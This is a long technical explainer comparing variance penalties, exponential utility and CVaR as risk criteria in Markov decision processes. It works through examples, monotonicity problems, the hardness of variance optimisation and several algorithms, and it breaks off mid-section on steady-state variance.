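# Variance penalties, exponential utility and CVaR as criteria for avoiding catastrophe

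## The three criteria and two policies that tell them apart

A risk-sensitive agent cares about more than its average result. To compare policies, it needs a criterion that turns each policy's spread of possible results into one number. Three criteria are common in the literature. The agent can maximise its average result minus a multiple of the variance, the expected value of an exponential utility, or the average of its worst few per cent of outcomes, known as CVaR. All three are risk-averse, but they penalise different things, so someone who wants an agent to avoid rare disasters needs to know which criterion achieves this.

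### Returns, policies and solving backwards

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves by chance to a next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the most general definition, in which the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far and may be random. Under the simplest kind of policy, the choice depends only on the current state, and the agent always takes the same action in that state.

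An episode is one run of a policy from start to finish, and the return, written G, is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them. Because chance enters at every step, the same policy yields different returns in different episodes. G is therefore a random quantity, and choosing a policy means choosing the distribution of G.

The classical criterion scores that distribution by its mean, E[G], and an efficient method exists for maximising it. Dynamic programming begins at the last step, where the best action is simply the one with the highest expected reward, and records that expected reward as the value of the state. One step earlier, each action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. The best of these sums becomes the value of the earlier state, and the calculation moves back another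 step until it reaches the start. In symbols,

$$V(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + V(s') \,\right]$$

where r is the immediate reward and s' the next state.

A small example from Grand-Clément's notes, shortened to one move, illustrates the idea. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while a second action swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0. Working backwards from these rewards, we value the actions at p and 1 − p, so the agent takes the first action whenever p exceeds one half.

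An agent that maximises the mean needs only one number per state, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Reward it has already collected adds the same constant to every remaining option, so the agent can ignore that reward when choosing between them. Criteria that depend on the whole distribution of G don't automatically allow this.

### What the average leaves out

The mean weights each outcome only by its probability. A loss of 1000 in one episode out of a thousand lowers it by 1, as much as a loss of 1 in every episode. An agent can therefore have a high expected return and still run a significant risk of catastrophic failure, which *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) calls unacceptable in applications such as autonomous driving and medical treatment planning. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) describes taking risk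 into account as increased awareness of "events of small probability and high consequences".

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives the textbook illustration of risk aversion, a choice between 50 for certain and a 5% chance of 1000. Both have a mean of 50, and most people take the sure 50. But this example involves no disaster, since the rare outcome is a large win and the worst is getting nothing. A person may turn down the lottery because they dislike spread of any kind or because they mind the likely zero, and neither attitude is the same as a fear of catastrophe.

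### The formulas

Farhi writes the criteria in terms of returns, where higher is better. Many other papers use costs or losses, which flips the signs and turns maximising into minimising. The CVaR level flips too, so a CVaR at "95% confidence" in a paper about losses is a CVaR at 5% for returns.

The oldest of the three criteria comes from finance. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return, because under that rule a diversified portfolio is never better than every undiversified one. He proposed that the investor treat expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The mean-variance objective subtracts a multiple of it:

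$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[G], \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Here λ sets how much average return the agent will give up to remove one unit of variance. A variant maximises the mean under a cap on the variance. The objective is easy to state, but Prashanth and Fu (2018) report in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that it is computationally hard to optimise in an MDP. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), practitioners in manufacturing and process control still prefer it because variance corresponds directly to what they mean by process variability.

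Exponential utility entered the theory of MDPs with Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. A utility function assigns a worth to each possible return, and if its curve bends downwards, a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Take the utility −exp(−βG), with β above 0. Average it over the outcomes, then convert the average back into units of return. The result is the entropic risk measure (ERM):

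$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right]$$

This number is a certainty equivalent, the sure return that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble G. Converting back doesn't change the order of the policies, so maximising the ERM is equivalent to maximising expected exponential utility. The parameter β controls how cautious the agent is. As β shrinks towards 0, the ERM approaches the mean, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the worst possible return (*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, 2025). Because β multiplies the return inside the exponential, the same β produces a different degree of caution if the units of reward change. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call the ERM the most widely used functional in risk-sensitive dynamic decision making, mainly because the mathematics stays tractable.

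The remaining criterion needs a preliminary notion, value at risk (VaR), which is a quantile of the return:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \min\{x : \mathbb{P}(G \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

At α = 0.05 it marks where the worst 5% of outcomes ends. It carries no information about how bad things get beyond that mark, a shortcoming that Chow and colleagues point out. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) answers this by averaging over everything up to the mark:

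$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

CVaR is the average return over the worst α of the probability, with outcomes ordered from worst to best. Related measures existed before, but CVaR optimisation goes back to *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* by Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999, in print 2000), which showed how to compute CVaR by optimising over a single threshold, without finding the VaR first.

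### Policies A and B

When G is normally distributed, the three criteria rank policies with equal means the same way. If G has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its ERM is exactly μ − βσ²/2 and its CVaR at 5% is about μ − 2.06σ. Both depend only on the mean and variance, so among policies with equal means, all three criteria pick the one with the least variance. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved a similar result for portfolios that must all reach the same expected return. They used it to check their new method on a mix of the S&P 500, government bonds and small-company stocks with normal returns, where the minimum-variance portfolio was the known right answer.

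Telling the criteria apart requires a lopsided distribution. Policy A is like insuring somebody for no premium, where the agent pays out 1000 in one episode out of a thousand and nothing happens in the rest. Policy B is like paying 2 for a lottery ticket that wins 1000 one time in a thousand.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return with probability 0.999 | 0 | −2 |
| Return with probability 0.001 | −1000 | +998 |
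| Mean | −1 | −1 |
| Variance | 999 | 999 |
| Mean-variance objective, λ = 0.01 | −10.99 | −10.99 |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | −2 |
| CVaR at 5% | −20 | −2 |
| ERM at β = 0.01 | about −314 | about −1.9 |

The means are quick to check. For A it is 0.001 × (−1000) = −1, and for B it is 0.999 × (−2) + 0.001 × 998 = −1.998 + 0.998 = −1. For the variance, measure distances from −1. A's usual outcome lies 1 above the mean and its rare one 999 below, so the variance is

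$$0.999 \times 1^2 + 0.001 \times 999^2 = 0.999 + 998.001 = 999$$

B's usual outcome lies 1 below the mean and its rare one 999 above. Squaring removes the signs of these deviations, so the two policies have the same variance. No choice of λ breaks the tie, and neither does a cap on the variance, since any cap allows both policies or excludes both.

The third moment, the average *cubed* distance from the mean, distinguishes A from B. Cubing keeps the sign of each distance, so the third moment is −997,002 for A and +997,002 for B. Markowitz had gambles like B in mind when he remarked that the third moment might be connected with a propensity to gamble. He observed that an investor who looks only at mean and variance never accepts a fair bet, whereas one who also cares about the third moment accepts some.

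VaR does separate the policies, but it ranks A above B, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about disasters. A's catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%, below the 5% cutoff, so the 5% quantile of A's return is the ordinary return of 0. For B the quantile is −2. A would still rank higher if its loss were a million.

For CVaR, take the worst 5% of A's outcomes. They consist of 0.001 of probability at −1000 and 0.049 at 0:

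$$\frac{0.001 \times (-1000) + 0.049 \times 0}{0.05} = \frac{-1}{0.05} = -20$$

Every outcome in B's worst 5% is −2, so its CVaR is −2. Many papers describe CVaR as the average return given that the return is at or below the VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions but not for A. A's VaR is 0 and all its outcomes are at or below 0, so this formula gives the plain mean of −1. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed distributions without jumps to avoid this complication, but A's distribution consists entirely of jumps, so its CVaR has to be calculated with the integral.

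For the ERM at β = 0.01, the exponent βG is −10 for A's disaster, and e¹⁰ is about 22,026. So

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-0.01G}\right] = 0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 22{,}026 \approx 23.03$$

and the ERM is −100 × log 23.03, or about −314. The disaster has one chance in a thousand and supplies some 96% of that expectation. For B the rare win contributes practically nothing:

$$0.999 \times e^{0.02} + 0.001 \times e^{-9.98} \approx 1.0192$$

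which gives −100 × log 1.0192, about −1.9. Read as a certainty equivalent, A's score means that the agent would rather lose 313 for certain than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1000.

CVaR and the ERM thus agree that A is the worse policy, but they disagree about how bad it is. A normally distributed return with the same mean of −1 and the same variance of 999 has a CVaR at 5% of about −66 and an ERM at β = 0.01 of about −6. A has a CVaR of −20, so it is better than the normal distribution by CVaR at this level, but it is far worse by the ERM. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an approximation in which the ERM is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance, which also gives −6 for both A and B. The approximation holds for small β, and 0.01 is not small when losses can reach 1000.

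### Three properties

Because one example can't show how a criterion behaves in general, researchers also compare criteria by their abstract properties. A criterion is monotone if a policy that does at least as well as another in every outcome never gets a lower score. It is positively homogeneous if multiplying all returns by a positive constant multiplies the score by the same constant. It is time consistent if a plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal when the agent judges it again later by the same criterion.

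The three criteria differ in monotonicity, positive homogeneity and time consistency. CVaR is monotone and positively homogeneous, as Rockafellar and Uryasev note, but it is not time consistent. The ERM is monotone, and it is time consistent when β is constant and there is no discounting, but it is not positively homogeneous. The mean-variance objective can violate all three properties. Because it can violate monotonicity, an agent using it may reject a policy that could only have made it better off.

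## What a variance penalty counts as risk

Suppose one policy always returns 0, while another returns 0 or 10 depending on a fair coin. The second policy never does worse than the first, and half the time it does better. Its mean is 5 and both outcomes lie 5 away from the mean, so its variance is 25. With λ = 1, its mean-variance score is 5 − 25 = −20. The first policy scores 0, so the agent chooses the first policy.

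Squaring causes this, since a return 5 above the mean adds as much variance as a return 5 below it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, work through the same coin toss for a general prize x. At λ = 1 the score is

$$\frac{x}{2} - \frac{x^2}{4}$$

The score rises until x = 1, where it equals 1/4, and then falls. Once the prize exceeds 2, the score is negative and the agent prefers getting nothing. A smaller λ only means this happens at larger prizes, since the score peaks at x = 1/λ and turns negative beyond 2/λ. A cap on the variance doesn't help either, because any cap below 25 rules out the chance of winning 10 and allows the policy that always returns 0.

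### When more reward lowers the score

To see where the problem begins, take any policy with mean μ and raise one of its outcomes, g, by a tiny amount ε. If that outcome has probability p, the mean goes up by pε and the variance changes by about 2p(g − μ)ε. The score therefore changes by

$$p\,\varepsilon\,\bigl[\,1 - 2\lambda (g - \mu)\,\bigr]$$

The bracket is the weight the agent gives to extra reward in that outcome. The weight is above 1 when g is below the mean, as it should be for a cautious agent. It falls as g rises, reaches zero when g is 1/(2λ) above the mean, and is negative beyond that point. In the coin toss with λ = 1, the weight reaches zero at 1/2 above the mean. The winning outcome is 5 above the mean, so its weight is −9.

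*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004, in print 2009) calls the set of returns that never exceed their mean by more than 1/(2λ) the "domain of monotonicity". Inside this set, the mean-variance objective never ranks a smaller return above a larger one. Returns with modest payoffs can fall outside the set. In the paper's example, one prospect pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. At λ = 1, the first scores 1.25 and the second scores 0.5625, although the second pays at least as much in every case.

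They also show what this does to an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. The safe asset pays back 1 per unit invested, the risky one pays between 0.97 and 1.05, and λ is 5. The mean-variance investor borrows to hold 2.08 times her wealth in the risky asset. If its payoff in the best state, which has probability 0.1, rises from 1.05 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, she holds only 0.057 times her wealth in it, even though the asset has become much more attractive.

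An agent that acts over several steps can also reduce variance by getting rid of gains it has already made. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) points out that a decision maker who has had unexpectedly large rewards early on may seek losses later to keep the variance small. If the agent in the coin example could destroy part of its winnings, its highest-scoring plan at λ = 1 would be to keep 1 of the 10 and destroy the other 9.

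### Normally distributed returns

The case for variance is strongest when returns are normally distributed, where the monotonicity problem can't arise. If two policies have normal returns with different spreads, the one with the wider spread has more very bad results and more very good ones, so neither can always do at least as well as the other.

The earlier formulas for the ERM and CVaR of a normal return, which depend only on its mean and spread, follow in a few lines. Write G = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with density φ. For the ERM we need the average of exp(−βσZ), and completing the square in the exponent gives it:

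$$-\beta\sigma z - \frac{z^2}{2} = -\frac{(z+\beta\sigma)^2}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The first term on the right is the exponent of a normal density with a shifted centre, which integrates to 1 with the usual constant. The second term doesn't depend on z. So

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta G}] = e^{-\beta\mu + \beta^2\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) = \mu - \frac{\beta}{2}\sigma^2$$

For normal returns, then, the ERM *is* the mean-variance objective with λ = β/2.

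For CVaR we need the average of Z over its worst α of probability. Let z_α be the α-quantile of Z. Since the derivative of −φ(t) is tφ(t), the integral of tφ(t) up to z_α is −φ(z_α), and dividing by α gives the average:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \mu - \frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

At α = 0.05 the quantile is −1.645 and the density there is 0.1031, which gives the earlier multiplier of 2.06.

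The criteria still differ in how heavily they penalize spread. CVaR's penalty is proportional to the standard deviation and the other two penalties are proportional to its square, which can reverse an agent's choices. Suppose an agent can swap a sure 0 for either a small normal gamble with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, or a larger one with mean 10 and standard deviation 4. At λ = 1 the mean-variance scores are 0.5 and −6, so the agent prefers the small gamble to the sure 0 but rejects the large one. The CVaR values at 5% are about −0.56 and 1.75, so under CVaR the agent rejects the small gamble and accepts the large one.

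Normality is a reasonable approximation when the return is a sum of many small rewards that depend only weakly on each other, but a bad one when a single event can dominate the episode, as a catastrophe does. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) argues that a criterion based on variance may disregard the harmful tail when costs are skewed towards harmful outcomes.

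### What a variance cap guarantees

Still, a low variance does limit disasters, whatever the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality makes this precise. For any return with mean μ and variance σ², and any shortfall k > 0,

$$\mathbb{P}(G \le \mu - k) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k^2}$$

The proof uses an arbitrary number u ≥ 0. If the shortfall is at least k, then μ − G + u is at least k + u, so its square is at least (k + u)². The average of (μ − G + u)² is σ² + u², so the probability of such a shortfall is at most (σ² + u²)/(k + u)². This bound is smallest when u = σ²/k.

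If a policy's return has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the chance that it is 70 or less is at most 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. If the return is normal, the chance is about 0.135%, so the bound is about 74 times too high. But the mean and variance alone can't give a tighter bound, because a policy that returns 70 with probability 0.1 and 103.33 otherwise has the same mean and variance.

If we use the inequality to set a variance cap, its looseness can make the cap far stricter than necessary. To guarantee that a shortfall of 30 or more has a probability of at most one in a thousand, we have to cap the variance at 0.90, whereas a variance of 94 is low enough if returns are normal. The cap of 0.90 also rules out harmless policies. For example, a policy that always returns 100, plus a bonus of 10 in one episode out of a hundred, has a variance of 0.99.

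### When consistency is the goal

An unusually good result is sometimes a problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a process that deposits material on a surface. The engineers want to deposit as much as possible, but they also want the components to be similar, and a component with too much material is as much an outlier as one with too little. A symmetric penalty then matches what they want.

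*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* tests a variance penalty on a simulated production line for superconducting wire, where an agent adjusts the current and voltage of a heater. The agent's reward depends on the wire's critical current, the most it can carry without resistive loss. A high critical current is valuable, but variation along the run reduces the share of wire that meets specification. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the standard deviation of the critical current late in the run fell from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes, while its mean fell from 339.7 to 318.3. That may be a good trade for a manufacturer with tight tolerances.

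The researchers also measured the average of the worst 10% of returns, over 400 runs for each setting:

| Penalty coefficient | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Average of worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

The smallest penalty cut the standard deviation by a quarter but did not change the worst tenth of outcomes. The largest penalty produced the best tail, though its standard deviation was well above the lowest. So even in a task that suits a variance penalty, reducing the spread is not the same as improving the tail.

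The experiment can't show what an exact variance penalty would do. The simulator is a model fitted to 970 minutes of sensor data, and the researchers added noise that they assumed to be larger near the limits of the heater's range. Their algorithm penalises a measure of how much its own value estimates fluctuate during training, rather than the true variance of the return, and the convergence proof requires only that this measure stay bounded.

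### Semivariance

If gains shouldn't count as risk, the obvious repair is to leave them out. Changing the way we measure distance isn't enough for this. Gini deviation, for instance, replaces squares with the average gap between two independent returns, but it still counts gains. Semivariance keeps the squares and drops every outcome above the mean:

$$\mathrm{SV}(G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(\mu - G,\, 0)^2\right]$$

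Markowitz devoted a chapter to semivariance in his 1959 book, also called *Portfolio Selection*, and argued that it tends to produce better portfolios than variance. It is also practical to compute, at least for portfolios. *Avoiding the Downside* notes that the book already showed how to find the best trade-offs between mean and semivariance by applying a fast procedure, the critical line algorithm, to series of past returns.

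Semivariance does distinguish policies A and B, at 998 for A and about 1 for B, but it doesn't restore monotonicity. In the coin toss between 0 and 10, the losing outcome is 5 below the mean with probability one half, so the semivariance is 12.5 and the score at λ = 1 is 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. The agent still prefers a certain 0 to the toss. A larger prize raises the mean, so the unchanged outcome of 0 counts as a bigger shortfall.

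Measuring shortfalls from a fixed target τ instead of the mean removes this defect:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\tau - G,\, 0)^2\right]$$

Raising any outcome now raises the first term and never increases the penalty. With a target of 0, the coin toss scores 5 and wins. But somebody has to choose the target, and that choice determines what counts as harm. If τ is close to the ordinary return, the penalty includes everyday shortfalls as well as disasters. A shortfall of 10 in every episode adds as much to the penalty as a shortfall of 1000 in one episode out of ten thousand.

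### Monotone mean-variance preferences

Maccheroni and colleagues' repair keeps the mean-variance objective wherever it behaves sensibly and changes it elsewhere. Suppose outcome g_i has probability p_i. Their score is

$$V(G) = \min_{q}\left\{\sum_i q_i\, g_i + \frac{1}{4\lambda}\left(\sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i} - 1\right)\right\}$$

where q ranges over all probability distributions on the same outcomes. The formula evaluates the policy under pessimistic probabilities, with a charge for moving them away from the real ones. If we allowed negative values of q_i, still summing to 1, the minimum would be the ordinary mean-variance score. For the coin toss at λ = 1 that minimum puts 5.5 on losing and −4.5 on winning, which gives −20. With negative values forbidden, the best the minimisation can do is put 1 on losing and 0 on winning, and the score is 1/4.

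An equivalent recipe is to cut down every return above some level κ to κ itself and then take the ordinary mean-variance score. When the return leaves the domain of monotonicity, κ solves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\kappa - G,\, 0)\right] = \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

In the coin toss, κ is 1. This equals the amount that the agent with the power to destroy its winnings would keep, because V is the highest mean-variance score available to an agent that can throw away any part of its return. *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolio Allocation* (Černý, 2019) characterises the markets in which investors can exploit this by setting money aside while improving the mean-variance efficiency of the rest.

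Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) describe V as the best monotone approximation to the mean-variance objective. With V, the investor who nearly abandoned the improved asset behaves more sensibly. She cuts her holding from 2.08 to 1.84 times her wealth and then keeps it there, however high the best payoff goes.

But ignoring gains above κ is a crude remedy. Wang and colleagues object that at λ = 1, all coin tosses with a prize of at least 1 have the same score, so the agent is indifferent between a coin toss for 1 and a coin toss for a million. It would also choose a certain 0.3 over an even chance of a million. Their version sets a minimum weight for every outcome. If that minimum is half the real probability, the score for a prize x above 1/2 is x/4 + 1/16, which keeps growing with x. The user must choose the minimum in advance, as well as λ.

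The repair may also change nothing in practice. *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* proves for one market model that every optimal strategy under the classical objective is also optimal under the monotone one.

The monotone version changes only the treatment of gains. At λ = 0.01, policy B's score rises from −10.99 to about −2, because most of its variance came from the rare win. Policy A never gets more than 1 above its mean, far below the threshold of 50, so its score stays at −10.99 and its rare loss of 1000 is penalized exactly as before.

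## Why variance is hard to optimise over many steps

Dynamic programming works for the mean because an agent can decide what to do in one state without knowing its plans for any other state it might have reached instead. With variance this is no longer true. The reason is visible in the formula

$$\mathrm{Var}[G] = \mathbb{E}[G^2] - (\mathbb{E}[G])^2$$

The average of G² is a sum over outcomes, so each branch of the future adds its own share. The squared mean isn't such a sum. Suppose a coin toss leads to state X or state Y, and the agent's mean returns from there are m_X and m_Y. Then

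$$(\mathbb{E}[G])^2 = \frac{m_X^2}{4} + \frac{m_X m_Y}{2} + \frac{m_Y^2}{4}$$

Because of the product in the middle, an extra unit of return in X changes the variance by an amount that depends on how well the agent would have done in Y. The agent therefore can't choose its best action in X until it knows its plan for Y, and vice versa.

### The missing term

The law of total variance shows what a backward calculation leaves out. Let r be the first reward and s' the next state, and let m(s') and v(s') be the mean and variance of the rewards still to come from s'. Then

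$$\mathrm{Var}[G] = \mathbb{E}[v(s')] + \mathrm{Var}[r + m(s')]$$

A recursion that stores one variance per state and averages backwards computes only E[v(s')]. It omits Var[r + m(s')], which measures how much the expected return varies between branches. If a fair coin toss leads either to a state that always gives a return of 0 or to one that always gives 10, both states have variance zero, but the return before the toss has variance 25.

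Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, writes out the full recursion for rewards with a discount factor γ:

$$v(s) = h(s) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')], \qquad h(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[(r + \gamma m(s'))^2\right] - m(s)^2$$

This looks like the ordinary recursion for a mean, with h in place of the reward, but h contains the means m, which change whenever the agent changes its later actions. Xia holds the means fixed by considering only policies whose mean return from every state equals a preset value. Among these policies, h depends only on the current action, and a standard method finds the one with the least variance. However, the user has to specify a mean for every state, and there may be no policy that achieves those means.

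### The refused reward

Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a two-step example in which the plan with the highest mean among those with zero variance turns down a guaranteed reward. The agent first chooses whether to quit with nothing or play. If it plays, it receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves to a second state, where it can take a further reward of 1 or refuse it.

An agent that sees only its current state can't do better than quitting. If it plays, the first reward is random, and it can't offset this in the second state because it acts the same way after a 0 as after a 1. An agent that also remembers its first reward can take the second reward after a 0 and refuse it after a 1, so its return is always 1, with no variance.

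The same thing happens with a variance penalty instead of a cap. At λ = 4 the possible plans score as follows:

| Plan | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the second reward | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Take it only after a 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take it only after a 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Never take it | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

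Refusing after a lucky start is the best plan for any λ above 2. Refusing lowers the average return by half a unit but gives no protection against a bad outcome, because the worst return is 1 whether the agent refuses or always takes the reward.

It also breaks time consistency. Suppose the agent has just received a 1 and applies the same criterion again. Taking the second reward now gives 2 for certain and refusing gives 1 for certain, so it should take the reward. Under the original plan it would refuse, but only because the first reward could have been 0, which is no longer possible. A backward calculation starts in the second state, where taking the reward is always better, so it never finds the original plan and arrives at the one that scores 0.5.

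To carry out the best plan, the agent needs an augmented state, which consists of the ordinary state and the reward collected so far. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that policies based on the time and this augmented state do as well as policies based on the whole history, provided the agent may randomise. Randomising can help when variance is capped. For example, if the cap is 1/2 and the agent must choose between a certain reward of 0 and a risky action with mean 1 and variance 1, it has to take the 0 unless it can randomise. Picking the risky action a quarter of the time gives a mean of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.44, which is within the cap.

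### Why the general problem is intractable

Adding the running total to the state doesn't make the problem easy. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. An algorithm for this whose running time grew only as a power of the length of the problem's description would also quickly solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

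The proof turns a known hard problem, SUBSET SUM, into a question about variance. The problem is to decide whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with the same total. For example, 3, 5, 6 and 8 can be, since 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. We build a decision process from the list as follows. With probability 1/2, the episode ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each integer and chooses there whether to gain or lose that amount.

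The return is 0 half the time, so its variance is zero only if the agent also finishes with exactly 0 after passing through all the states. It can do this if and only if the list can be split into two groups with equal sums, one taken as gains and the other as losses. A fast way to tell whether a zero-variance policy exists would therefore also solve SUBSET SUM quickly. This holds whether or not the agent randomises, and whether it sees the running total or the full history.

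Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove the stronger result that the problem is *strongly* NP-hard for policies that depend only on the time and the ordinary state. This means that it stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small. The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has three conditions, such as "x is true" or "z is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds.

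In the corresponding decision process, either the agent moves to a random clause or the episode ends with reward 0. At a clause, the agent picks one of the three options, receives +1 if the option is "true" and −1 if it is "false", and moves to a state for that variable. There it chooses +1 or −1 again, and the variance is zero only if the two rewards always cancel. An agent that sees only the current state has to make the same choice at a variable no matter which clause it came from, so its choices form one consistent assignment of true and false. If it could see the running total, it could always get zero variance by picking the opposite sign.

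### Tracking the mean and the second moment

SUBSET SUM is hard only when the integers are very large. With small integers, the list of totals reachable after each step stays short. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to build pseudopolynomial algorithms, whose running time grows as a power of the largest reward rather than of its number of digits.

If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and there are T steps, the running total takes at most 2KT + 1 values. With 10 ordinary states, 100 steps and rewards between −100 and 100, there are about 200,000 augmented states (pairs of an ordinary state and a running total), which is manageable. Other rewards can first be rounded to a fine grid, and the resulting error can be bounded.

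A policy determines the probability, at each step, that the agent is in a given augmented state and takes a given action. The possible sets of these probabilities obey linear constraints, and both the mean E[G] and the second moment E[G²] are linear in them. The achievable pairs of mean and second moment therefore form a polygon, which linear programming can search efficiently. The achievable pairs of mean and variance need not form a polygon. For example, a sure 0 and a sure 1 both have variance zero, but choosing between them with equal probability gives a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4.

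For a fixed mean, minimising the variance is the same as minimising the second moment, so one linear program solves the problem exactly. If the mean can vary, Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide its range into narrow intervals. In each interval, they find the smallest second moment and subtract the square of the interval's upper end to estimate the smallest variance there. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, the precision and K.

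The guarantee allows for errors in both mean and variance. For example, if the required mean is 50, the estimate might be close to the smallest variance for a required mean of 49.9 or 50.1. If the smallest variance rises steeply near 50, the estimate can be far from the right value at 50. Mannor and Tsitsiklis left open whether a pseudopolynomial algorithm can find the exact trade-off.

### Guessing the mean

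Several later algorithms use the fact that the mean is the point from which the average squared distance is smallest. For any number y,

$$\mathbb{E}[(G-y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}[G] + (\mathbb{E}[G]-y)^2$$

The variance is therefore the minimum of the left side over y, and maximising the mean-variance objective is equivalent to

$$\max_y \; \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G - \lambda (G-y)^2\,\right]$$

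where π stands for the policy. With y fixed, the squared mean has gone, and what remains is the expected value of a function of G. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, solve this inner problem by ordinary dynamic programming. Their augmented state contains the amount still needed to reach y. Each reward reduces that amount, and at the end the agent pays λ times the square of whatever is left.

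Xia and Yu's algorithm starts with any policy, sets y to its mean, finds the best policy for that y, and repeats. The score rises each round until the policy stops changing, which happens after finitely many rounds and gives a local optimum. They also prove that the agent doesn't need to randomise when variance is penalised rather than capped.

In the refused-reward example, the algorithm can miss the best policy. If λ = 4 and the algorithm starts with the plan that always takes the second reward, then y = 1.5. A return of 2 is worth 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1 and a return of 1 is worth 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, so the agent still takes the reward after a lucky start, and the algorithm stops with a score of 0.5. If it starts from y = 1 instead, a return of 2 is worth 2 − 4 = −2 and a return of 1 is worth 1, so the algorithm finds the refusing plan, which scores 1. After a lucky start, the agent prefers to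 refuse the reward when y is below 1.375 and to take it when y is above 1.375.

Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm finds the global optimum if states and actions form convex sets and both the rewards and the next state depend linearly on them. The multi-period portfolio problem satisfies these conditions, and in their test all five starting guesses led to the same answer. The conditions fail in their inventory problem, where a manager with room for 10 items places orders over ten periods. For initial stocks of 5 or more, some starting guesses led to a plan that was only locally optimal. These plans scored close to the best, but the theory doesn't guarantee this for other problems.

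To check the inventory results, Xia and Yu solved the inner problem for every y from −300 to 400 in steps of 0.1. This brute-force search is slower, because it solves the problem about 7,000 times instead of a handful, but it has a global guarantee. Some y on the grid lies within 0.05 of the best policy's mean, and by the identity above, the best policy loses at most λ × 0.05² at that y. The policy found for that y must do at least as well, so with λ = 2 the search is within 0.005 of the best possible score. The amount of computation still depends on the number of possible running totals, so this doesn't contradict the hardness results.

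### Steady-state variance

The running total is unnecessary if we penalise a different variance. Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a process that never ends and penalise the long-run variance of the reward *per step*. For a fixed y, the agent collects r − λ(r − y)² at each step, where r is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. These amounts add up, so dynamic programming works on the ordinary state.

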